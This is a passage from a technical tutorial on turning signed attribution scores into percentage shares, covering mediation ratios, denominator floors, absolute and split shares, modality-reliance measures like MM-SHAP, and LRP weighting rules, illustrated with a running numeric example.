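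With a single intermediate variable, or mediator, the calculation needs three numbers from linear regressions: the effect of the cause on the mediator (a), the effect of the mediator on the outcome when the cause stays fixed (b), and the direct effect of the cause on the outcome (c′). The indirect effect is ab, and the total effect is c = ab + c′. The indirect and direct effects are like signed scores that satisfy completeness, and the proportion mediated, ab/c, is the net share of the indirect effect.

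Preacher and Kelley calculate the proportion mediated, which is the indirect effect divided by the total effect, for 432 high school students in Colorado. They ask whether students who value achievement more are less deviant because they are less tolerant of deviance. The indirect effect is −0.0281 and the total effect is −0.0383, so the proportion mediated is 73%, with a 95% confidence interval from 46% to 136%. The interval is wide and includes shares above 100%, even though the total effect is fairly well measured, at about four standard errors from zero.

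On the same data, Preacher and Kelley also divide the indirect effect by the direct effect. The direct effect is −0.0102, only 1.2 standard errors from zero. The ratio is 2.7, but its interval runs from −4.2 to 147.7. They calculate both intervals with the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the original data and records how much the result varies. This method doesn't require the ratio to follow a normal distribution, but it can't remove the uncertainty from the denominator.

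*A Simulation Study of Mediated Effect Measures* (MacKinnon, Warsi and Dwyer, 1995) tested how large a sample is needed to estimate these ratios. The study simulated a cause, a mediator and an outcome with known effects, using samples of 10 to 5,000 observations and 64 combinations of effect sizes, and repeated each simulation 500 times. Different formulas for the standard error of the indirect effect itself agreed closely from about 50 observations, except when the cause had only two values. Accurate estimates of the proportion mediated required at least 500 observations. The ratio of the indirect to the direct effect did not stabilize until 2,000 observations, even when all the variables were continuous.

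A rule of thumb in the field is to compute the proportion mediated only with at least 500 observations and a standardized total effect of at least 0.2 in size. An effect of that size means that a change of one standard deviation in the cause changes the outcome by a fifth of a standard deviation. The Colorado study narrowly misses both thresholds, with 432 students and a standardized total effect of −0.19. A total effect that just meets both thresholds would be about 4.5 standard errors from zero. Stated in standard errors, the rule applies to any estimated total, including one from sampled Shapley values.

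Collecting more data doesn't always solve the problem. Miočević, O'Rourke and colleagues (2017), in *Statistical properties of four effect-size measures for mediation models*, compared the two ratios with two standardized measures. Both standardized measures divide the indirect effect by the standard deviation of the outcome, and one also adjusts for the spread of the cause. For models with one mediator, they ran 1,000 simulations for each of 320 combinations of effects and sample sizes. As the samples grew from 10 to 1,000, the standardized measures became less biased and more stable. The ratios did not steadily improve, and their confidence intervals did not consistently narrow.

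This is probably because some of the simulated total effects were exactly zero. In those cases, a larger sample reduces the error in the estimated total but also brings the estimate closer to zero, so the ratio can remain as erratic as before. When the direct effect was medium or large and the sample had at least 500 observations, Miočević and colleagues found no excessive bias in any of the four measures. None of the true effects in these simulations were negative, so a small total can make the ratio unstable even when no effects cancel.

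The total can be small even when the individual effects are substantial, because they can cancel. ATLAS, a programme to keep athletes off steroids, strengthened participants' reasons for avoiding the drugs but also their reasons for using them, and these changes pushed their intentions in opposite directions. If two such effects cancelled exactly and there was no direct effect, the proportion mediated would be undefined even though both effects were real.

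Researchers often report the ratio anyway. *Mediation analysis methods used in observational research* (2021), a review of published studies, found that over a third of them reported the proportion mediated, including 21 with fewer than 500 participants. It advises against the measure for such small samples, for effects with opposite signs, and for effects too small to matter in practice. In those cases, reporting the indirect effect with a confidence interval may be enough. For attribution, the equivalent is to report the score in the output's units.

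These sample sizes don't apply directly to every attribution method. Direct logit attribution involves no random sampling, so its total for a single prompt has no sampling error, even when the total is small. Slightly rewording the prompt can still change its net shares greatly.

In a footnote, Alwin and Hauser observe that when effects oppose each other, a component can be larger than the total effect, and the sizes of the proportions sum to more than one. As a possible solution, they suggest dividing each component by the sum of the components' absolute values. This denominator, the gross total G, is close to zero only if every score is. When the last score in the running example moves from −4.9 to −5.1, G changes only from 17.9 to 18.1.

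### Flooring the denominator

Chen and colleagues combine the two totals. They divide by the net total when there is little cancellation and otherwise use a multiple of the gross total as a floor, the smallest size that the denominator can have. Their function, SafeDenom, is

D = sign(T) · max(|T|, βG)

where sign(T) is +1 for a positive total and −1 for a negative one, and β is a constant that they set to 0.8. In the running example, βG is 0.8 × 14 = 11.2, which is larger than T = 4, so every score is a fraction of 11.2. The shares are 54%, 27%, −36% and −9%.

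| Last score | Denominator, D | Part 1 | Part 2 | Part 3 | Part 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 11.2 | 54% | 27% | −36% | −9% | 36% |
| −4.9 | 14.32 | 42% | 21% | −28% | −34% | 1% |
| −5.1 | −14.48 | −41% | −21% | 28% | 35% | 1% |

No share can now exceed 1/β in size, which is 125% when β is 0.8. However, the shares no longer sum to one. Their sum is T/D, which equals r/β whenever the retained fraction r is below β. In the original example, the sum is 0.29/0.8, or 36%. The sum falls towards zero as the positive and negative scores come closer to cancelling out.

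A value of 0.8 makes the floor apply very often. For a positive total, r falls below 0.8 as soon as the negative mass is more than a ninth of the positive mass. With scores of +9 and −1, SafeDenom divides by the net total of 8, but with +9 and −2 it divides by 0.8 × 11 = 8.8. For most sets of scores with substantial cancellation, the net total therefore determines only the sign of the denominator.

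Chen and colleagues need a floor because their method, UNPACK, divides many times. It starts with the contributions of a model's components to the predicted token and traces this credit backwards. At each component, it splits the credit among the items that the component combines, such as earlier positions in the text, and then among the earlier components that produced those items. Both steps use signed proportions, and they repeat until all the credit reaches the input tokens.

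Errors compound because each division multiplies the result of the one before. Without a floor, net shares with a retained fraction of 4/14 have absolute values that sum to 3.5. If every division had this much cancellation, the absolute amount of credit would grow 3.5-fold each time and reach about 3.4 million times the original after 12 divisions. The net credit would still equal the original amount, but it would be a small difference between very large positive and negative amounts. With β at 0.8, the absolute amount can grow by a factor of at most 1.25 per division, or about 15 over 12 divisions.

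Chen and colleagues tested the floor by varying β on 15 short prompts. They reused the token-blanking test from the previous section, in which the predicted token's probability should fall faster when the highest-scoring tokens are blanked first.

| β | Prompts passed | Average gap between the two probability curves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53% | 0.002 |
| 0.2 | 100% | 0.046 |
| 0.4 | 100% | 0.045 |
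| 0.6 | 100% | 0.060 |
| 0.8 | 100% | 0.046 |
| 1.0 | 100% | 0.053 |
| 1.5 | 100% | 0.045 |
| 2.0 | 100% | 0.045 |

Without a floor, the method passed on 8 of the 15 prompts, which is no better than chance. It passed on all 15 at every positive value of β tested. Fifteen prompts are enough to show that the floor matters, but not to distinguish between those positive values. A method with a true pass rate of 82% would pass on all 15 about one time in twenty. The evidence is stronger for the default of 0.8, which also passed on all 300 sentences in the main experiment. The sweep included no values between 0 and 0.2, so the smallest floor that would work is unknown.

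The net total T can never be larger in size than the gross total G, so when β is 1 or more, SafeDenom always divides by G or a multiple of it and takes only the sign from T. The rankings at these values were as good as with a lower floor, which shows that this test depends little on the net total.

The sweep also can't show that a floor improves the ranking when someone calculates shares only once. In a single division, SafeDenom and the net total have the same sign, so dividing by either ranks the parts identically. The ranking changes in UNPACK because credit on different paths through the model is divided by different denominators. If the scores in one division nearly cancel, that division can inflate all the credit on its path relative to other paths.

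The test also doesn't detect the missing credit, because it uses only the order of the scores. If each division kept 36% of the net credit, as in the running example, only about 0.6% would remain after five divisions. Chen and colleagues then restate the token scores as percentages of the total positive credit. This makes the scores easier to read but doesn't restore completeness, because they still don't add up to the logit being explained.

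The floor makes the jump at T = 0 smaller but doesn't remove it. When the last score moves from −4.9 to −5.1, part 1's share goes from 42% to −41%. This is a much smaller change than the one without the floor, from 6,000% to −6,000%, but it still reverses the interpretation. At exactly T = 0, the usual convention that sign(0) = 0 would make the denominator zero, so sign(0) must be defined as 1 or −1 instead.

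Dividing by βG without the sign of T would remove the jump, but UNPACK needs the sign. Without it, a component whose contributions had a negative sum would pass on net credit of the opposite sign to the credit it received. The same conflict affects any rule that gives each part a share of c · a_i, where c is the same for every part. The shares sum to c · T, so a positive sum requires c to have the same sign as T, and every share must change sign when T does. The shares could avoid a jump only by shrinking to zero as T approached zero, which would leave every part with almost no share of a close decision.

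## Dividing by the sum of absolute values

Dropping the signs avoids this conflict. Each part's absolute share is the size of its score divided by the gross total G, the denominator that Alwin and Hauser suggested for opposing effects. In the running example G is 14, so the absolute shares are

6/14 = 43%, 3/14 = 21%, 4/14 = 29%, 1/14 = 7%

These shares lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. They are defined unless every score is zero. They change gradually as the positive and negative scores come closer to cancelling. The table shows this for the same changes in the last score as before.

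| Last score | Net total, T | Gross total, G | Part 1 | Part 2 | Part 3 | Part 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 4 | 14 | 43% | 21% | 29% | 7% |
| −4.9 | 0.1 | 17.9 | 34% | 17% | 22% | 27% |
| −5.1 | −0.1 | 18.1 | 33% | 17% | 22% | 28% |
| −7 | −2 | 20 | 30% | 15% | 20% | 35% |

Part 1's absolute share falls by less than half a percentage point between −4.9 and −5.1, where its net share changes sign. In general, changing the size of one score by δ changes each absolute share by at most δ/G.

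### Keeping the signs

A variant divides the signed score a_i by G, which gives 43%, 21%, −29% and −7% in the running example. No value can exceed 100% in absolute value, and each has the same sign as its score. SafeDenom with β = 1 gives the same numbers when T is positive, but it reverses all the signs when T is negative.

The drawback is that the signed values sum to T/G, not 1. In the running example they sum to 4/14, or 29%, which is the retained fraction r. A reader who sees all four values can therefore work out how much cancelled and recover the net shares by dividing each value by the sum. For part 1, dividing 43% by 29% gives 150% when the unrounded values are used.

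Published absolute shares sometimes keep the scores' signs, as here, and sometimes drop them. The two versions can give different results when shares are added. The first and third parts together have 14% of the gross total with signs and 71% without them.

### Direction and cancellation

Absolute shares don't show the direction of each contribution. The scores +6, +3, −4 and −1 give the same shares as −6, −3, +4 and +1, and the same as +6, −3, −4 and +1. The output is 4 above the reference value in the first case, 4 below it in the second and equal to it in the third. Sixteen combinations of signs produce these shares, with net totals ranging from −14 to +14.

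In the film review, the word scoring −4 has a larger absolute share than the word scoring +3. Someone told that the −4 word accounts for 29% of a favourable rating will assume that it helped to produce the rating, although it lowered the model's estimate. It would be accurate to say that the word produced 29% of the upward and downward movement combined.

The absolute shares also omit the amount of cancellation. Part 1's 43% is a share of 14 units, which is how far the output would lie above the reference value if every score were positive. In the running example, the output rose by only 4, less than part 1's score alone. Publishing the sign of each score and the value of r alongside the absolute shares would restore this information, because each net share is the absolute share divided by r, with a minus sign if the score and the total have opposite signs.

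### Merging and splitting parts

Suppose the film review contains one more word, which the model splits into two tokens scoring +5 and −5. The tokens add 10 to the gross total if we count them separately, but nothing if we first add their scores to get a single score for the word.

| | Two tokens | One word |
|---|---|---|
| Gross total, G | 24 | 14 |
| Share of the extra word | 42% | 0% |
| Share of part 1 | 25% | 43% |
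| Net total, T | 4 | 4 |

Part 1's share changes by 18 percentage points, although its score and the output are the same in both columns. Merging a positive part with a negative one lowers G by twice the smaller of the two scores' sizes. The merged part's share is no larger than the sum of the two separate shares, and every other part's share stays the same or rises. A group of parts can therefore get a larger absolute share just because a researcher divides it more finely.

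In *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference*, since revised with newer models, Mohammadi (2024) measured the effect of grouping on language models that stand in for customers in market research. The prompt describes two flights by price and travel time and asks the model to choose A or B. The output is the log-odds of A over B, and the reference is the same prompt with an underscore in place of each word. Mohammadi calculates a Shapley value for each piece of the prompt, then adds up the absolute shares of the two prices and two travel times. This sum, the attribute share, is meant to measure how much the answer depends on the flights themselves rather than on the wording around them.

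For one model, Qwen 3.8 27B, the median attribute share over 16 versions of the question depended heavily on the grouping.

| Grouping | Number of parts | Median attribute share |
|---|---|---|
| Every word separate | 49 | 19.1% |
| Each price or time grouped with the words around it | 10 | 40.8% |
| Prices and times separate, everything else in one part | 5 | 64.7% |

The share rises in the second row because a phrase such as "costs $200" also includes the credit for "costs". In the third row, positive and negative effects of the other words cancel inside a single part. Other choices mattered much less. Eight alternative versions, which used a different placeholder for missing words or a different output scale, gave medians between 16.4% and 24.6%.

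Mohammadi recalculated the Shapley values for each grouping, which also changes how joint effects are split among the parts, so grouping the other words can even lower the attribute's share. In one of Mohammadi's constructed examples, an attribute adds 1 to the output, a second part subtracts 1/3, and the output drops by a further 1 only when all three parts are present. The Shapley value splits this joint loss into thirds, so the scores are 2/3, −2/3 and −1/3, and the attribute's share is 40%. If the second and third parts are merged, the joint loss is split into halves, the scores become 1/2 and −5/6, and the attribute's share falls to 37.5%.

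The number of parts affects the shares even when no scores cancel. If all 49 pieces of the prompt had scores of equal size, the four attributes would have 4/49 of the total, or 8%. If each attribute's score were ten times the size of each of the other 45 scores, the four attributes would still have only 40/85, or 47%.

A small share is therefore weak evidence that something has no effect on a model's output. The median attribute share for Meta's model Muse Glimmer was 8.6%, about what four average pieces would have together. But on all ten questions where one flight was cheaper and no slower, or faster and no more expensive, the model gave that flight a probability above 90%.

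### Many small errors

Errors in estimated scores can be positive or negative, so they partly cancel in the net total. In the gross total they accumulate. Suppose the running example contains 45 more parts that have no effect on the output, and each estimated score has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.2. The average size of such an error is

0.2 × √(2/π) ≈ 0.16

so the irrelevant parts add about 45 × 0.16 = 7.2 to the gross total of 14. Together they receive about a third of the new total, 21.2, and part 1's share falls from 43% to 28%. None of these 45 parts need look important, since each has an average share of less than 1%.

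If the errors are independent, their signed sum typically differs from zero by only 0.2 × √45 ≈ 1.3. With ten times as many irrelevant parts, this difference would grow to about 4, but their contribution to the gross total would grow to 72. The inflation mainly affects parts whose true scores are close to zero. For a part with a large score, such as 6, errors raise the score on some runs and lower it on others, so its absolute value averages out correctly.

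Taking four times as many samples halves the errors, so the irrelevant parts would add 3.6 and receive about 20% of the total. Researchers can also use standard errors to estimate how much of a gross total could be noise. In one of Mohammadi's examples, the four attributes of a flight question have an absolute share of 11.2%, which together with their scores implies a gross total of about 7. The largest standard error listed for any word is 0.05. If all 45 other pieces had errors of that size, noise would add at most about 1.8 to the gross total. Removing it would raise the attribute share only to about 15%, so noise doesn't explain why that share is low.

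### How much a model relies on each kind of input

Absolute shares are a common way to measure how much a model relies on text compared with other modalities (types of input), such as images, audio or video. An older approach removes a modality and measures how much accuracy falls. On MuChoMusic, a set of multiple-choice questions about music, replacing the recording with noise or silence made little difference to the accuracy of several models. However, accuracy can't identify a model that uses the recording but gives the wrong answer.

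In 2023 Parcalabescu and Frank introduced MM-SHAP, which measures reliance without regard to whether the answer is correct. They developed it for models that combine images with text, and later extended it to models that generate text. MM-SHAP calculates a Shapley value for every text token and every patch of the image. The image's share is then

Σ |a_i| over the image patches / Σ |a_i| over all patches and tokens

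and the text has the remainder.

One advantage of absolute values is that scores with opposite signs don't cancel. If half a recording raises a model's confidence in an answer and the other half lowers it equally, the signed scores sum to zero even though both halves affected the model. Mohammadi makes the same argument about flight prices. A low price for flight A and a low price for flight B push the answer in opposite directions, so their signed scores could cancel exactly even if both prices strongly influenced the model.

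Dividing by the sum of absolute values gives a modality the same credit for opposing an answer as for supporting it. This makes the results of *Investigating Modality Contribution in Audio LLMs for Music* (Morais and Fuentes, 2025) harder to interpret. Morais and Fuentes applied MM-SHAP to two models on MuChoMusic. They divided each recording into as many segments as the question had text tokens, so that neither modality would gain from having more parts. They then masked segments and tokens and measured the change in the logits of the model's original answer.

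| Model | Accuracy | Audio's absolute share |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Audio | 44% | 23% |
| MU-LLaMA | 30% | 50% |

The more accurate model relied less on audio. Leaving out a worked example from the prompt made little difference, with audio shares of 21% and 47%. The task mattered much more. When Qwen-Audio had to describe recordings, its audio share rose to 73%. (The paper prints 0.73%, which must be a misprint because it would be a fall.)

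MU-LLaMA's even split between audio and text counts negative scores as well as positive ones, so it doesn't show that the two supported its answers equally. Morais and Fuentes found that the model's negative audio scores were as strong as its positive ones. Suppose the audio scores summed to +5 and −5, while the text scores were all positive and summed to 10. Audio's share would be 50%, even though its scores cancel out and text accounts for the whole net change. If audio and text have equal numbers of parts and their scores are pure noise of the same typical size, the expected split is also 50%. Noise may have contributed here, because the estimates used a default setting of ten random samples.

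Qwen-Audio's low audio share is equally easy to misread. For a question about a sound effect, the positive scores for the word "bell" in its answer were concentrated where the bell rings in the recording. The model had found the relevant sound, but the audio share was low because the many text tokens had much larger scores.

#### Speech in noise

Changing the quality of one modality gives a better test, because a sensible measure should change with it. Cappellazzo, Petridis and Pantic (2026), in *Dr. SHAP-AV*, did this with six models that transcribe speech from sound and video of the speaker's lips. They added background voices at increasing volume and measured the effect of each piece of audio and video on the log-probability of each word or word fragment in the transcript. For most of the models, audio's absolute share fell from 63–73% with clean sound to 39–46% at −10 decibels, where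 the noise has ten times the power of the speech. Auto-AVSR's audio share stayed at about 57% throughout, which Cappellazzo and colleagues attribute to the model's fixed weights for combining the two modalities.

The changes are in the expected direction, which supports using absolute shares to compare the same model under different conditions. The levels are harder to interpret, because a corrupted piece of audio that lowers a word's probability counts towards audio's share just as much as a correctly recognised piece. Cappellazzo and colleagues conclude that the models remain biased towards audio even in severe noise, but an audio share of 40% could mean that the model still extracts useful speech from the recording, that the noise disrupts its predictions, or both. The sum of the signed audio scores would help to distinguish these cases.

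Estimation errors could also keep the share from falling further. The study equalises the influence of the two modalities, for example by masking two pieces of audio for every video frame when a model's audio has twice as many pieces per second. Equal errors in the two modalities would then pull the share towards 50%. Cappellazzo and colleagues used 2,000 sampled combinations because estimates from smaller samples varied more, especially in heavy noise. Two sampling methods gave similar results, which makes a large error less likely, but both have the same upward bias for scores near zero.

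The absolute shares also differ sharply from the effect of removing a modality. With clean sound, deleting all the video barely changed the error rates, while deleting all the audio raised them by a factor of ten to a hundred or more for most models. Yet video had roughly a third of the gross total. The Shapley value averages over inputs with many pieces of sound missing, where the lips are probably much more useful than alongside a complete recording.

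#### Correcting for the number of parts

Equalising the number of parts is difficult for video, since a film may have hundreds of frames and a question only a dozen words. Pollard and Wray (2025), in *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words*, therefore report two measures for models that answer multiple-choice questions about videos. They treat each frame and each word as a part, and the video, the question and the answer options as three modalities. Their first measure is the usual absolute share. The second, the per-feature contribution, replaces each modality's sum with its mean:

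share of video = M_V / (M_V + M_Q + M_A)

Here M_V is the average size of a frame's score, and M_Q and M_A are the averages for the words in the question and in the answers.

If 100 video frames score 0.1 each and ten words of text score 1 each, both modalities contribute 10 to the gross total, so video's absolute share is 50%. Video's per-feature share is only 0.1/1.1, or 9%, because a typical frame matters much less than a typical word.

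Pollard and Wray tested six models on 50 questions from EgoSchema, a collection of first-person videos. The correction reversed the order for three of the models.

| Model | Frames | Video's absolute share | Video's per-feature share | Accuracy | Accuracy lost without video |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenBiLM | 10 | 9% | 31% | 20% | 0 points |
| LLaVA-Video | 64 | 15% | 16% | 72% | 26 points |
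| VideoLLaMA3 | up to 180 | 30% | 14% | 70% | 26 points |

Of these three models, VideoLLaMA3 has the largest absolute share for video and the smallest per-feature share. When Pollard and Wray masked the video, its accuracy fell by the same amount as LLaVA-Video's, although its absolute share was twice as large. This suggests that part of the difference in absolute share comes from the number of frames, but 50 questions are too few to be sure. FrozenBiLM's accuracy was no better than guessing among five options, so masking the video could not be expected to lower it.

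Cancellation and noise may also inflate video's absolute share in VideoLLaMA3. Pollard and Wray found that frames showing almost the same scene could have very different scores. If two such frames have opposite signs, both add to video's share, whereas a single longer clip containing both would add only the difference between their magnitudes.

Even with the correction, the result depends on how a researcher divides the input. If each frame in the example above became two half-frames scoring 0.05, video's absolute share would stay at 50% but its per-feature share would fall from 9% to 5%. Adding blank frames with scores of zero would also lower the per-feature share without changing what the model uses. Unlike the absolute share, which describes the modality as a whole, the per-feature share describes its typical part.

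The same problem affects an experiment in which Pollard and Wray added wrong answer options. As the number of new options rose from 5 to 20, the per-feature share of the answers fell and the shares of the video and the question rose. They interpret this as greater use of the video. But extra options that matter little would lower the average score of an answer word, and that alone would raise the other two shares.

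#### Absolute shares for display

One way to limit these problems is to present absolute shares but analyse the signed scores. *Which Modality Decides?* (Hasić, Wang and colleagues, 2026) largely does this. Its method, Counterfactual Modality Attribution (CMA), searches for a small change to an image and its text that changes a classifier's prediction. It then restores the original image alone, the original text alone and both together. The change in log-odds divides exactly into an image effect, a text effect and an interaction, which is the part of the joint effect that the separate effects do not explain.

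Hasić and colleagues normalise the sizes of these three terms for visualization and warn that the resulting shares hide both signs and cancellation. In their opening example, a classifier diagnoses a collapsed lung because of a tube in the X-ray, although the accompanying report contradicts the diagnosis. The image has a share of 86.8%, the text 12% and the interaction 1.2%. These shares show that the image dominated, but not whether the report lowered or raised the score.

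Hasić and colleagues look for suspicious predictions by comparing the three signed terms with those from a sample of training inputs and flagging unusual combinations. They tested this on images of digits paired with text, after training a classifier to exploit artificial clues in a few of the inputs. At a threshold that produced no false alarms on normal inputs, the method flagged every case that relied on a clue in the image and 74% of those that relied on a clue in the text. Their tables, however, report absolute shares, and they use the largest share to identify the dominant modality.

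That use works well when there are only three terms. In a separate test, Hasić and colleagues trained one classifier to depend on the image and another to depend on the text, and ran 100 inputs through each. CMA gave the largest share to the correct modality every time. MM-SHAP did so for 97% of inputs to the text classifier but only 28% for the image classifier. On average, MM-SHAP gave text 65% of the gross total for the text classifier and still gave it 55% for the image classifier.

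The absolute values alone cannot explain this failure, because CMA's shares also use them. One possible cause is that MM-SHAP adds up the scores of many tokens and patches, so small effects and errors can accumulate, while CMA treats each modality as one part. Another is that the methods use different references. MM-SHAP masks pieces of the input, while CMA replaces them with realistic alternatives. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

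### Absolute values before or after averaging

A Shapley value is an average of effects over many orders of entry. Taking the absolute value of this average can give very different shares from averaging the absolute values of the individual effects.

Mohammadi illustrates this with two edits to a prompt. The log-odds of answer A are −1 with neither edit, +1 with either edit alone and −1 with both. Whichever edit comes first raises the log-odds by 2, and the other then lowers them by 2. Each edit comes first in half of the orders, so

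- averaging first gives |(2 − 2)/2| = 0 for each edit
- taking absolute values first gives (|2| + |−2|)/2 = 2 for each edit.

With the first calculation, the gross total is zero and the shares are undefined. With the second, each edit's share is 50%. If we add a price change that always raises the log-odds by 1, its share is 100% with the first calculation and 1/5, or 20%, with the second.

Real edits can behave this way. For Muse Glimmer, putting both flights on one line raised the log-odds of A by 0.38 when it was the only edit and lowered them by 0.38 when Mohammadi added it after nine others. Its average effect was −0.08. The attribute share uses the sizes of the final averages, so an edit or word with strong but inconsistent effects can have a share near zero.

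This also happens to the prices. The price of flight B had a Shapley value of only −0.03 in Muse Glimmer's answer, but deleting it from the complete prompt changed the log-odds by 1.5. The Shapley value is an average over prompts, and many of them contain few other words, so a price means little in them. Mohammadi therefore reports three numbers for each piece of the prompt: its Shapley value, its effect when added alone, and its effect when removed from the complete prompt.

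Averaging scores before taking absolute values keeps the connection with completeness and lets errors cancel before they enter the gross total. Taking absolute values first measures how much a part moves the output in either direction, but it counts incidental fluctuations in full, and more sampling will not remove their contribution.

The same choice arises when a researcher combines scores from several inputs. In a linear model with the average prediction as the reference value, each feature's scores average zero over the inputs, so averaging before taking absolute values would give a gross total of zero. To compare the importance of features in such a model, a researcher has to take absolute values first.

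For a model that generates text, the absolute value can be taken before or after summing over output tokens. Morais and Fuentes take it before, as do Cappellazzo and colleagues. Suppose a piece of audio raises the log-probability of one word by 1 and lowers that of the next by 1. It then contributes 2 to the gross total, although its effect on the log-probability of the whole sentence is zero. Taking absolute values first is appropriate if the aim is to measure any use of the audio, but not if the aim is to explain why the model produced that sentence.

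### Edges in circuits

Absolute normalisation also helps researchers find circuits, the parts of a model's internal network that perform a task. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, represent a language model's computation as an attribution graph, whose edges are signed contributions from one internal feature to another. The edges entering a feature add up to its input before the activation function. To simplify a graph, Anthropic's researchers take the absolute value of every edge, scale the edges entering each feature to sum to one, multiply the edges along each path to the output, and add up the results. Credit can't grow along a path as it does in UNPACK without a floor, but two paths with opposite effects add up when they should cancel. In tests on 20 prompts, this measure still predicted the effect of deleting a feature better than the feature's activation or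 its direct edge to the output did. However, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, found that choosing a circuit's edges by size alone often misrepresents the original model's behaviour, because it can select too many edges with negative scores. The signs can also be unreliable. In two combinations of model and task, 9.1% and 6.5% of the edges changed sign between samples of the data. The researchers tried reserving a fixed fraction of the circuit for the edges with the largest positive scores. With the standard selection algorithm, this brought the circuit's behaviour closer to the full model's in three of six validation tests and moved it further away in the other three.

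## Separate budgets for positive and negative scores

Split shares keep the direction of each contribution by giving each sign its own total, P for the positive scores and −N for the negative ones. In the running example P is 9 and N is 5, so the split shares are

support: 6/9 = 67%, 3/9 = 33%

opposition: −4/−5 = 80%, −1/−5 = 20%

In the film review, the first word accounts for two thirds of the total positive score for a favourable rating, and the third word accounts for four fifths of the total negative score.

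### Direction and stability

Each share lies between 0 and 1, each group sums to 1, and a part's group shows whether its score was positive or negative. Reversing the sign of every score swaps the two groups, so a reader can tell the original scores from the reversed ones. Net shares and unsigned absolute shares stay the same when every sign is reversed.

Split shares also stay stable when the net total is close to zero, because they don't use it. When the last score moves from −4.9 to −5.1, part 1's share of the support stays at 67%, and the last part's share of the opposition rises from 55% to 56%. As long as a negative score stays negative, changing it doesn't affect the shares of the positive parts.

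Ranking the negatively scored parts separately can be useful in itself. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, tested such a ranking on a network that classifies handwritten digits. They scored every pixel in images of a 3 as evidence for an 8, then inverted the pixels with the most negative scores first. The network's score for 3 fell sharply, and partway through the test the network classified the images as 8s. The test worked less well on images of a 4 scored as a 9, where the score for 9 rose only moderately.

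### What the percentages leave out

Split shares don't show how large either group is. The scores of −4 and −1 have shares of 80% and 20%. Those shares stay the same if both scores shrink to a tenth of their size, or if both grow tenfold and push the output far below the reference value.

| Scores | Support | Opposition | P | N | Net total, T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +6, +3, −0.4, −0.1 | 67%, 33% | 80%, 20% | 9 | 0.5 | 8.5 |
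| +6, +3, −4, −1 | 67%, 33% | 80%, 20% | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| +6, +3, −40, −10 | 67%, 33% | 80%, 20% | 9 | 50 | −41 |

Publishing P and N beside the shares restores the missing information. Multiplying a share by its group's mass gives the size of the original score, so an 80% share of a mass of 5 is a score of size 4. A reader can then calculate every other kind of share. Part 1's net share, for example, is 67% × 9/4 = 150%, and its absolute share is 67% × 9/14 = 43%.

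P and N also help when a score crosses zero and its part moves from one group to the other. This usually makes little difference. If the last score in the running example rises from −0.01 to +0.01, the part goes from 0.2% of the opposition to 0.1% of the support. But a part alone in its group has a share of 100%, however small its score. With scores of +6, +3 and −0.01, the third part provides all of the opposition, and only the value of N shows that the opposition is close to zero.

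Errors in the scores affect the smaller group more. In the earlier example with 45 irrelevant parts, the errors add about 3.6 to each group. They then make up 29% of the support and 42% of the opposition, and part 3's share of the opposition falls from 80% to 47%.

Merging parts of opposite sign still changes the other parts' shares. If four parts score +6, +3, −4 and −1, merging the +6 and −4 parts gives one part scoring +2. The part scoring +3 then goes from 33% of the support to 60%, and the part scoring −1 goes from 20% of the opposition to 100%. Publishing the positive and negative masses doesn't help, because the merger changes them too, from 9 and 5 to 5 and 1.

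### Fixed weights for the two groups

Splitting the shares gives two totals of 100%, one for positive scores and one for negative scores. Bach and colleagues combined the two groups into a single total by giving each a fixed weight. AttnLRP builds on their method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Both methods pass credit backwards from the output, dividing each neuron's credit among its inputs.

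The simplest version divides the credit in proportion to each input's signed contribution to the neuron's sum, which gives net shares. These shares can grow without limit, and Bach and colleagues offer two remedies. One adds a constant to the magnitude of the denominator, but this loses some of the credit, as SafeDenom does. In their tests on digits, they used the simplest version because the lost credit was a particular problem when they scored one digit as evidence for another.

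Their other remedy treats the two signs separately:

s_i = α · a_i / P for a positive score

s_i = −β · |a_i| / N for a negative score

with α − β = 1. (Bach and colleagues write the condition as α + β = 1, which is the same rule with the sign of β reversed.) The positive shares sum to α and the negative shares to −β, so together they sum to one. If the neuron also adds a constant, called a bias, the bias takes part of the budget for its sign and the inputs' shares no longer sum to exactly one.

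| Weights | Part 1 | Part 2 | Part 3 | Part 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 2, β = 1 | 133% | 67% | −80% | −20% |
| α = 2.25, β = 1.25 | 150% | 75% | −100% | −25% |
| α = ½, β = −½ | 33% | 17% | 40% | 10% |

The second row repeats the net shares. Net shares always follow this rule with α = P/T and β = N/T, so the data determine the weights. Fixing the weights at 2 and 1 instead assumes in advance that the opposition is half as strong as the support. The results are similar here only because P is nearly twice N. If the opposition shrinks to −0.4 and −0.1, part 3's net share is −4.7%, but its share under the fixed weights is still −80%.

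The last row uses Bach and colleagues' example, where both weights are ½ in their notation. Both groups then receive positive shares, so the reader can no longer tell support from opposition.

In return, the shares cannot grow without limit. With weights of 2 and 1, their absolute values sum to 3 even when the scores nearly cancel. But this limit applies only to a single division, and growth compounds from one division to the next, as in UNPACK. Tripling at each of 12 layers would multiply the absolute amount of credit by about 530,000. In practice, some of this credit cancels when a neuron receives both positive and negative amounts from the layer above.

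The rule also requires at least one positive and one negative score. If every score is positive, nothing takes the −100% and the shares sum to 200%. The rule also fails when the net total is negative. For example, scores of −6, −3, +4 and +1 get shares of −67%, −33%, 160% and 40%. Multiplying these shares by the total of −4 assigns −6.4 to the part that scored +4.

Bach and colleagues present the weights as a manual control over how much positive and negative evidence matters. That is reasonable for a heatmap, where a viewer may want to see weak opposing evidence more clearly. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* uses the rule in this way for networks that classify tissue images. It applies the weighted rule to the convolutional layers, which detect local patterns, and uses net shares with a constant in the denominator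 for the final layers. Chen and colleagues object to this freedom of choice because different LRP rules give different scores for the same prediction, and the method provides no basis for interpreting a score or choosing between rules.

### Scaling each sign by its largest score

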